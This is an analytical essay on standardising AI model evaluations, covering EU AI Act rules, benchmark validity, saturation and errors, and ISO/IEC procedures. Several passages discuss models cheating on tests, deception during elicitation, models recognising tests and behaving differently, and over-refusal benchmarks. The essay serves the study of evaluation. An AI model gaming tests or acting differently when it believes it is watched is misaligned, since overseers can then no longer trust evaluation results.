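AI developers could save money in a similar way only if several governments required the same kind of test, since otherwise there would be no duplicate tests to avoid. The governments would have to agree on a method in enough detail that choices such as the one between ARC Prize's two harnesses, or among METR's three ways to count cheating, could not change the result. They would also need some way to check the laboratories, as governments do with Good Laboratory Practice, and would have to promise to accept one another's data. The ISO and NIST documents on AI testing contain no such promise.

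The product would also have to be the same everywhere. A pesticide's active ingredient is the same substance in Canada and Japan, but a chatbot may have different instructions, safeguards and languages in each country, and its developer may update it next week. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to what METR calls a "railfree" version, and a result from one would not automatically apply to the other. Mutual acceptance for AI would need a rule about which changes to a model make earlier test data unusable.

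A common standard would also save less money on an ordinary AI benchmark than on a pesticide. ARC Prize's best run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, so repeating it in another 2.5 regions would cost about $65,000. On the OECD's assumptions, the common system saves almost €19 million per pesticide. The case for a common AI standard would be stronger for tests that need specialists or human volunteers, because each repetition takes a lot of people's time.

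Some repetition is still useful. OpenAI discovered how much the harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score by rerunning the public games with different settings. If everyone had accepted the first result, the problem might have taken longer to find. A government that accepts foreign data could still pay for occasional repeat tests, which would cost much less than repeating every test.

### Legal certainty

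Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable general models, to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. (The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, so the current wording may differ.) Existing standards don't yet supply a complete protocol for these models.

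The two halves of the requirement are also hard to combine, because a protocol becomes standardised when many people agree to keep it the same, whereas the state of the art keeps changing. OpenAI's models went from 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% with Astra, all on the official or Standard harness. A committee that had chosen this benchmark in July to rank the leading models would have had to look for a harder one in September. A committee might do better to standardise the rules for choosing and reporting a benchmark, and list the benchmarks in an annex that it can change quickly.

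A harmonised standard would give providers more certainty. Article 40(1), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* reproduces, extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models. Without such a standard, a provider has to argue that its own protocol is good enough and can't be sure the regulator will agree. EN 18286:2026 doesn't solve this problem because it covers quality management, not model evaluation.

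In the meantime, providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. A code of practice is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not give providers the presumption of conformity in Article 40.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security (European Commission, 2025), appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". A provider may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. That exception makes sense for a model that fails even easy versions of a dangerous task under generous conditions. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on them, so it would give no guidance to a hospital that wants to test its chatbot.

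Appendix 3 of the chapter, as the International Network summarises it, requires providers to demonstrate that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. Cheating threatens it, because a model can get the right answer without having the ability the tester wanted to measure. External validity means test results also hold in the real world. Reproducibility means another laboratory could run the same test on the same model and get a similar result.

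The Code is more demanding about elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix requires methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way providers expect customers to use it. Providers might adjust the computation the model uses to answer, its tools, its prompts or its fine-tuning (additional training for a task).

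Under these rules, a low score from a harness that discards a model's reasoning would be hard to defend if customers and criminals can use the model with its reasoning intact. The Standard harness may be the fairest way to compare models from different companies, but a provider that wants to show its model lacks a dangerous ability should use something closer to the Provider Adapter. A harmonised standard would have to specify which purpose each protocol serves.

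The Code leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how much evidence is enough. One provider might show reproducibility by repeating a test twice in-house, and another might pay an outside laboratory to repeat it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with validity and reproducibility at each stage from design to documentation. These are only suggestions, and a provider that followed them all would still have no guarantee of satisfying the regulator.

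A harmonised standard could settle such questions and give providers legal certainty, even if the standard was poor. If the committee chose a weak protocol, providers could follow it and be presumed to comply with the law while missing a serious risk. Legal certainty is a reason to write a standard, but it benefits everyone else only if the protocol is good.

### A market for testing

A common standard would let a buyer who wants an independent test of a chatbot ask several laboratories for the same test and choose between them on price, speed and service. Without one, the buyer may get offers from a careful laboratory and a careless one. Both will deliver a percentage and a report, and the careless laboratory can probably charge less. If buyers can't tell the difference, careful laboratories will struggle to charge for their extra work.

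The argument that a common standard would bring in buyers is familiar in economics, but the evidence for it in AI testing is thin. The International Network expects businesses and governments to need third-party evaluators, and it wrote its guide partly to help new ones get started. This forecast comes from public bodies that want more evaluators, and it doesn't show that a standard would attract buyers.

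A standard could make it cheaper to enter the market by settling how much testing is enough. ARC Prize's twelve runs with Astra cost about $359,000, which many small laboratories could not afford. The Network considers it an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use less computation count as good practice. If a committee decided that one run on each harness was sufficient, a laboratory could do the testing for about $45,000, and a competitor that ran all twelve would not look more thorough just because it had spent more.

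According to the OECD, companies spend €236.5 million a year on tests of new pesticides and would spend €443.4 million without the common system for chemicals. The difference is money that companies save and testing laboratories don't earn, so the chemicals evidence doesn't show that standards create a thriving market for laboratories. Mutual acceptance of AI results could likewise mean fewer paid tests for each model. Laboratories would gain overall only if lower costs and clearer results persuaded enough new customers to buy tests.

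Buyers also want different things. The Network gives the example of companies that use AI to screen job applicants. A company worried about missing good candidates should look at recall, the share of suitable applicants that the system finds. One that wants to avoid interviewing unsuitable people should look at precision, the share of recommended applicants who are suitable. A standard could define both measures and require laboratories to calculate them the same way, but a single score that combined them could lead one of these buyers to the wrong product.

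Testers of the most advanced models also depend on the developers. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its own coding harness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and reports that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A standard could require every tester to disclose terms like these. A developer could still turn away any laboratory it didn't like, though, unless a law on auditors gave testers a right of access.

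## Why do some evaluators say it is too early to standardise?

Many people who test AI systems doubt that the field has enough good tests to standardise yet. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has argued that most scientific and engineering fields gradually turn exploratory research into rigorous standards, and that model evaluation has to mature in a similar way. Those who think it is too early give five main reasons, some of which apply only to a standard that prescribes fixed questions.

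### Tests that may measure the wrong thing

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with an AI model, then had 29 experts read the rest, which left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

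Benchmarks that reuse existing questions can have problems that are easy to miss. Examiners setting a maths exam for students without calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from such an exam would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

These percentages describe only what is written in the papers, so a benchmark could be valid even if nobody explained why. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exact figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, though the one for statistical tests is so low that a few misread papers would hardly matter.

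*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. The researchers dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, then compared the rankings on the other 48.

Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed with one another. But benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were often nearly uncorrelated, and some pairs were negatively correlated, meaning that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do badly on the other. A buyer comparing two chatbots could find that one scores as safer on one refusal benchmark and the other scores as safer on a second.

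Agreement between benchmarks also depended more on how they scored answers than on their subject. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by an AI model. In their regression, sharing a format affected agreement about twice as much as sharing a subject did (0.275 against 0.138).

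BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. If a standard named BBQ accuracy as the test for bias, a developer might pass by improving the model's reasoning without addressing its bias.

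Safety may have several largely unrelated parts, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Similarly, the Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs that need not correlate. But a standard would still have to specify which parts of safety it covered, and a single score called "refusal" or "bias" would not show this.

Evaluators expressed similar doubts in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in September 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, a PhD candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more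 sources of variation. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, nonetheless considers test results among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models.

The best reply to these evaluators is that some tests hold up and that checking them is practical. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark, so researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to count how often models turn down harmless requests. In the data from Desai and colleagues, models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, as expected. OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal benchmarks, also fitted the label "over-refusal" much better than "reasoning", "knowledge" or "comprehension".

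The whole study took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips. The developer of a new benchmark could do a smaller version by running some of the same models and comparing the scores with the published data. A committee could ask to see the results, but it would still have to define bias or harm, because correlations don't show which definition is right.

### Tests that age faster than standards

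ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, writes standards itself and estimates in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that a standard often takes 18–36 months to get from proposal to publication. Two benchmarks of programming ability, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, became much less useful within that time. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model gets the code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. SWE-Bench Pro is harder but of the same type.

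| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| A standard, from proposal to publication (ITU's estimate) | 18–36 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, from its release to OpenAI's announcement that it had stopped reporting scores | 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro, from a pass rate of 23.3% to one of 80.3% | 8 months |

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024) and abandoned it in February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). If a committee had proposed the benchmark as a standard on the day of its release and worked at the fastest pace in ITU's range, the standard would have come out the same month OpenAI abandoned it.

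Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the same problem in 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the scores of the top models are too close to tell apart. Let s₁ be the best model's score, s₅ the fifth-best, and SE the random error to expect in the difference between them. Then

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the differences among the top five could easily be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

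The count of 29 depends a lot on how one calculates the error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 85%. Under their rule the index is 0.77, which counts as saturated. If all 500 questions count, the index is 0.003, which is far from saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using every question, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same one of five categories, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about whether half of them are saturated.

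One response is to write much harder tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark is released. It also describes a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Such a test would be of little use to a committee at first, because every model would get the same score. Low initial scores also don't guarantee that a test will stay useful for long, as OpenAI's rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

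A test's ageing matters less if the standard sets a minimum instead of ranking the best models. If every current chatbot passes a valid test of whether it refuses to help with phishing, the test will still catch a later one that fails. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can be good news when models have really mastered a task. But ageing still matters for tests of dangerous abilities. Once every new model passes a test of whether it can help with a cyberattack, the test can no longer distinguish a moderately dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

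### Errors in the questions

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified because of flaws in the benchmark as well as high scores. It audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers examine each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't ask for. For example, the tests for one problem required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, although the problem could be solved in several ways. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

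Since OpenAI picked problems that were hard for its model, the error rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower than 59.4%. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 82 of the 500 (16%) were flawed. A model that failed all 82 could score 83.6% at most, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. If a standard had used this benchmark with a pass mark of 85%, a model that had never seen the problems would have had little chance of passing, whereas one that had memorised the original solutions could have passed easily.

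Expert review had not prevented these errors. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove flawed ones. A standards committee would probably not have checked them more carefully.

SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended in February 2026, had similar problems. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Software engineers had judged 249 tasks broken, and AI agents under human supervision had judged 200 broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered so little that incomplete solutions could pass, which made the benchmark too easy.

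OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks measure, so it has an interest in finding fault with questions its models get wrong. However, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, also labels the first benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Epoch AI has had to correct one of its own benchmarks, FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, had errors. The error rate was only slightly lower in the hardest group, where 19 of the 50 problems had errors.

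Defenders of standards can reply that people found these errors because the benchmarks were widely used, and that a common standard would bring more users and more scrutiny. That is plausible, but errors also have to be corrected, and a standard could slow that down. Epoch could correct FrontierMath by releasing a new version. If the problems had been printed in an international standard, a committee would have had to agree on a revision, and laboratories might have kept using the wrong answers in the meantime. This seems to me a decisive objection to printing questions in the standard itself, but not to a standard that refers to questions maintained by somebody else.

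### Tests that become targets

Once developers know which test matters, they can raise a model's score without improving what the tester cares about. The simplest way is to train on the questions, which can happen by accident when they are on the internet. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem in SWE-bench Verified, to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact wording from the description for some problems, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to do so.

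GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. The audit shows that contamination happened, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it adds to a score.

A developer can also tune a model to a test's format without training on the questions. Bean and colleagues warn that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks. They note that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, though they think contamination is the likely cause. Desai and colleagues found that format had a large effect, which suggests that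 training a model on a test's format could improve its results.

Some evaluators also worry that models recognise tests and behave differently during them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. A fixed standard might make this worse, since every laboratory would send the same questions in the same words. Mallen told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Even without such a goal, a model could still be more careful when it recognises a test.

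Tests can become targets without a standards body. SWE-bench Verified and GSM8K did because they were popular, and any test that enough customers care about will probably go the same way. New questions help against memorisation. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of it in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete solution. Keeping questions secret is another option, although the four private benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were about as saturated as the 56 public ones, and four is too few to conclude much. Neither new nor secret questions would stop a model from noticing that it is taking a test.

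### Who sits on the committees

A company could gain a lot from small choices in a standard, such as which of ARC Prize's two harnesses laboratories must use.

The best-known figures on committee membership come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its report *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) counts 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies among the 143 members of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Together these two groups made up 55% of members, while academics made up 16% and civil society 9%. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies.

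The group could identify only 143 members of the committee, which ITU says has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. Of those 143, 78 represent companies or consultancies, so if the committee has 300 members, the true share from companies or consultancies could be anywhere from 26% to 78%. A headcount is also a crude measure of influence, because one well-prepared engineer may affect the text more than several people who rarely speak. ITU believes that large technology companies have disproportionate influence because small companies, civil society and many delegations from poorer countries lack the time and money to take part.

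These figures show that companies have the opportunity to shape test methods in their own favour, and that outsiders have trouble finding out who takes part in writing the standards. They do not show that any company has used that opportunity. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of AI standards after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory.

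There are some safeguards. The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was involved in this process "much more than usual" and that several of its officials were following the discussions. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country with a stake in a draft European standard can comment during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to a national standards body. But they would be commenting on a finished draft, not helping to write it. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, academics recommend that the Commission be ready to issue its own specifications through a more open process.

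AI companies already have a great deal of influence over testing without standards. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, promoted it, and later told other developers to stop using it. It also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power over outside evaluators. A standards committee with too many company representatives would at least have minutes, drafts and some members from elsewhere. Excluding the companies would also exclude many of the people who know how to test these systems.

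### Standardising less, or for a shorter time

People who want standards despite these objections have suggested four ways to make them safer. The table shows how much I think each would help.

| Remedy | Wrong thing measured | Ageing | Errors | Tests as targets | Company influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise procedure and reporting, but not questions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
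| Keep numbered versions of the test set | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Set expiry dates | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Start with a Technical Specification | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

A standard that leaves out test questions avoids the risk that they will go stale or turn out to be wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for audits of leading AI companies, in which auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own methods. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that could form part of such a process. Benchmark developers using it define what they are measuring, justify their choice of tasks, report uncertainty and explain any item they skip. This would expose weak tests, but a laboratory could complete the checklist and still measure the wrong thing.

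Evaluators agree on much of the procedure. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions among the International Network's members. They agreed on clear objectives, repeatable methods, a separate account of each evaluation and checks on the quality of results, but not on how flexible report templates should be or how to test whole systems. According to the AI Security Institute, Singapore's institute had published its own advice on whole systems by July 2026, but the Network had not yet published its guidance on agents.

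Several evaluators have already voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a small procedural standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes questions about conflicts of interest. It states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, used the standard to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days for Astra, but that it received only four. NPR reports that SecureBio also narrowed its assessment. The standard could not get SecureBio more time, but it let readers compare the four days with the 20-day figure.

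Leaving the questions out of the standard would make results harder to compare, as with ISO/IEC's Part 2. Errors would also move from the standard to the laboratories' own question sets, which may get less scrutiny than a famous benchmark.

Numbered versions would let everyone use the same questions while still allowing corrections. Epoch AI published a list of changes with the second version of FrontierMath and kept the first version available. Evaluators have to report the version number with every score, because corrections can change the results a great deal. If every error in the first version had made the official answer wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on that version and 100% on the second. New versions can also replace questions that models have memorised, but laboratories then have to retest older models to compare them with new ones. Whoever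 maintains the test also has to keep paying experts to check it.

A fixed expiry date for a test is simple but easy to get wrong. A two-year limit would have kept SWE-bench Verified in force until August 2026, six months after OpenAI had abandoned it. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that benchmark developers should instead decide in advance what would trigger a revision or retirement, such as the top models becoming statistically indistinguishable. That trigger suits a test that ranks models, but it would be a mistake to retire a minimum safety test just because every model passes. An audit that finds more than a set share of faulty questions would be a better trigger for both kinds of test.

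Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A developer's update could invalidate a safety score within days. Expiry keeps people from relying on old evidence, but evaluators still have to produce new evidence. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, the replacement it recommended also turned out to be faulty.

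Starting with a Technical Specification would let laboratories try out a method before it became a full standard. JTC 21 has approved a specification on unwanted bias in machine learning, and *Standardised bias?* distinguishes it from a standard. A specification commits regulators to less if the method fails, but the same committee would write it, possibly with the same faulty questions. It also wouldn't give developers the legal certainty of a harmonised standard, and the lack of that certainty is an advantage while the method is still being tried out.

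## What must a method show before a standards body will adopt it?

If METR wanted ISO and IEC to publish its time horizon as an International Standard, both parts of the ISO/IEC Directives would apply. Part 1 contains the procedural rules: who may propose a document, who votes on it and how long each step may take. A new edition of Part 1 came into force on 5 October (ISO/IEC, 2026). Part 2 contains the rules for drafting the text, and the new Part 1 cites its 2021 edition (ISO/IEC, 2021).

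A method can satisfy both sets of rules without proof that it measures what its name suggests. Laboratory accreditors, committee members who read the draft and, for chemical tests, the OECD demand such proof.

### Who can propose a method

Under ISO/IEC procedural rules, a proposal for new work in SC 42, the joint subcommittee on AI, must come from a national standards body, a committee or its secretariat, the management of ISO or IEC, or an outside organisation with a "category A" liaison. METR could not propose its method itself, so its most direct route would be to persuade a national body, such as the American National Standards Institute, to do so.

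Category A liaisons are for non-profit organisations that are open to members worldwide or across a broad region and have a process for reaching consensus. METR is a research non-profit without a membership, so it would probably not qualify. A consortium such as MLCommons is a better candidate. A category C liaison lets an organisation join the working group that drafts a particular document, but not propose or lead a project. Organisations in either category can comment on drafts but can't vote.

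The proposer must supply at least an outline of the text, nominate a project leader and make "a substantial case for the market relevance" of the work. The proposal also lists existing documents on the subject and describes who would benefit or be affected. If it includes METR's own text, METR must give written permission. Proposers must now also assess whether gender is relevant to the work (ISO circular, 2026). These requirements do not include a validation study.

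### From proposal to publication

An International Standard normally goes through six stages. "Participating members" are the countries that have agreed to work on a committee's documents and vote on them.

| Stage | What happens | Agreement needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members decide whether to start | Two-thirds of those voting, plus experts from at least four or five countries | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides |
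| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | Same as enquiry | 6 weeks |
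| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | None | Up to 6 weeks |

The requirement for experts may be harder to meet than the vote. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five countries that voted for the project must each nominate an expert to work on it. METR would therefore need people in several countries who understand its method and whose employers will pay for their time.

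If only participating members vote at the enquiry stage, the limit on negative votes means that at least 75% must be in favour, so the two-thirds rule makes no difference. With 30 votes, eight countries can block the draft. The two-thirds rule matters only when enough other countries vote in favour to bring the share of negative votes within the limit. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a country that opposes METR's method has to explain what is wrong with it.

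The periods in the table add up to 44 weeks if there is one eight-week round of comments. Drafting takes much of the remaining time, and committees have to respond to every comment. ISO/IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months. An International Standard must also reach the enquiry stage at least six months before that limit, although it can get one extension of up to a year. A Technical Specification gets no extension. If the limit counts from registration, SC 42's project on red teaming, which began in April 2025, has until April 2028.

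Time spent on interlaboratory testing does not count towards the limit. SC 42 could therefore ask several laboratories to try METR's method before voting on it, without risking cancellation. The models and tasks would still age during the trial.

A committee can also skip the approval vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. If the experts can't resolve their disagreements, the committee can publish a Technical Specification instead. That requires a draft from the working group and a single eight-week vote with a two-thirds majority. Competing Technical Specifications can coexist, so SC 42 could publish METR's method alongside a different way of measuring how much work a model can do.

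The committee must review a published document by its "stability date". For a first edition, the date can be at most five years after publication, and each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. The committee may start a revision earlier. This new system starts on 1 May 2027, according to ISO's circular.

ISO and IEC can correct errors faster than they can replace outdated material. They don't need a new vote to correct a mistake that could lead to incorrect use of a standard, which could include a wrong answer printed in it. They can't use a correction to update outdated material, so replacing a test item that has leaked into training data would require an amendment or a revision, with the usual votes. After two amendments, they must publish a new edition instead of a third.

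### Adopting a document that already exists

ISO announced that a single adoption process would, from 5 October 2026, replace two shortcuts for documents written elsewhere: the "fast-track" procedure, and the transposition of publicly available specifications in JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology to which SC 42 belongs. Many guides to standards still describe these shortcuts, which are out of date.

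A document can enter this process in two ways. A participating member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison can propose it with its owner's consent, or the owner can apply to become a "Recognized Submitter", which requires a two-thirds majority in an eight-week vote. The status lasts two years at first, and the owner has to submit its first document within six months, or a year with an extension. METR could use either route, since national bodies can propose other people's documents.

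The committee then holds a four-week vote on whether to start, which again needs a two-thirds majority. If it passes, the document goes straight to the 12-week enquiry vote. Publication takes six more weeks, so the fixed periods total 22 weeks, half the total for the ordinary route. Recognition as a submitter adds eight weeks.

This faster route makes it harder to change the document. If the vote succeeds but the chair decides that technical comments require immediate changes, the adoption ends. The document can then enter ordinary development, unless its owner has asked in advance to rule that out. An organisation that wants to keep control of later editions also has to repeat the adoption process for each revision. This route would therefore suit a stable reporting format much better than a set of tasks that METR might want to replace every year.

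Adoption also relaxes the rules about content. An existing document must still follow ISO/IEC policies on patents, trade names and copyright, and be neutral between different kinds of tester, but the other drafting rules are "recommended but not required". So it could become an International Standard this way even if it did not meet every rule for a newly written test method.

The easiest formal route for METR's method is a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that still exists although the JTC 1 procedure with a similar name has ended. The chair can put an outside organisation's published document to an eight-week vote, which needs only a simple majority to pass. After six years, ISO and IEC must convert the specification into another type of document or withdraw it.

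### What the text has to contain

A laboratory that has never spoken to METR should be able to run the test from the document. The drafting rules from ISO/IEC require a text to be "comprehensible to qualified people who have not participated in their preparation". They also set out the usual parts of a test method. The terms come from chemistry and engineering, but they fit a behavioural test quite well:

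| Part of a test method | Equivalent in a behavioural test |
|---|---|
| Principle | The property and how the test measures it |
| Reagents and materials | Test items |
| Apparatus | Harness and automated grader |
| Preparation of samples | Model version, settings and safeguards |
| Procedure | Elicitation, number of attempts and order of tasks |
| Expression of results | Metric, calculation and uncertainty |
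| Test report | Report |

The acceptance criterion is absent because it belongs in a performance standard.

Every requirement in a standard also has to be objectively verifiable. The drafting rules ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong", so they would also rule out "The tester shall make adequate efforts to elicit the model's abilities". A committee could instead require testers to tune their prompts on a separate set of items, spend at least a stated number of hours doing so and keep the logs. An auditor could check all of that, but would find it harder to verify that the tester did the work well.

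A standard can specify a result instead of a process. In their drafting rules, ISO/IEC prefer performance requirements to design requirements. For example, a standard should require a table to withstand a given load, not to have four wooden legs. For a harness, a committee could choose a model with publicly available weights and require every laboratory's harness to get within a few points of a reference score. Laboratories could then use different software. But a harness that works well with the reference model might still understate a newer model's abilities, and ISO/IEC acknowledge that specifying performance can lead to long and expensive testing.

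The rules also discourage requiring equipment made by a single manufacturer. Where such equipment is not readily available, the document has to describe it well enough for "all parties" to carry out comparable tests. If a company hosts an AI grader and later withdraws it, for example, a laboratory cannot build the same one from its name. A committee would need to specify either a grader that laboratories can keep or the accuracy that any replacement must achieve on a set of human-graded answers.

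When several methods are adequate, a standard should in principle specify only one. If it includes more, it can designate one as the "referee" method for settling disputes. For example, a standard could allow both of ARC Prize's harnesses but specify which one to use when a buyer and a developer disagree about a score.

The method also has to be accurate enough to determine whether a product meets the requirement. The test report must identify the sample, the edition of the standard, the method, the results and how the laboratory calculated them, the date, any deviations from the procedure, and anything unusual that happened, which would include cheating by a model.

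### Testers and laboratories

ISO/IEC 17007 gives guidance on writing documents suitable for conformity assessment. Its central idea is neutrality between first-party, second-party and third-party testers.

A neutrally worded standard doesn't guarantee that every tester has the same access to a model. METR relied on OpenAI for the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, which helps a tester find out whether a model has cheated. OpenAI could run the same check at any time, but a buyer could not. A neutral standard would have to list the access every tester needs, and a laboratory without it could not claim to have followed the method.

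Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against the competence requirements in ISO/IEC 17025, which distinguishes between validating a method and verifying it. A laboratory validates a method by gathering evidence that the method is fit for its intended use. It must validate methods it developed itself, non-standard methods, and standard methods that it has modified or wants to use outside their original scope. A laboratory that uses a standard method as written only has to verify that it can perform the method properly and achieve the required performance.

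With a standard for METR's time horizon, laboratories would no longer each have to validate their own version. They could instead verify their competence by testing a model with a known result and getting close to that result. The model would need to stay available, which is another reason to use one with public weights. But a laboratory that changed the harness to suit a new model might have modified the method, in which case it would have to validate the change.

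Laboratories can validate a method by using reference materials with known properties, deliberately varying the conditions, comparing the results with those of another method, or comparing results between laboratories. For a behavioural test, a reference material could be a model that researchers have trained to give harmful answers to a known share of requests. If the test result were very different from that share, something would be wrong with the items or the grader.

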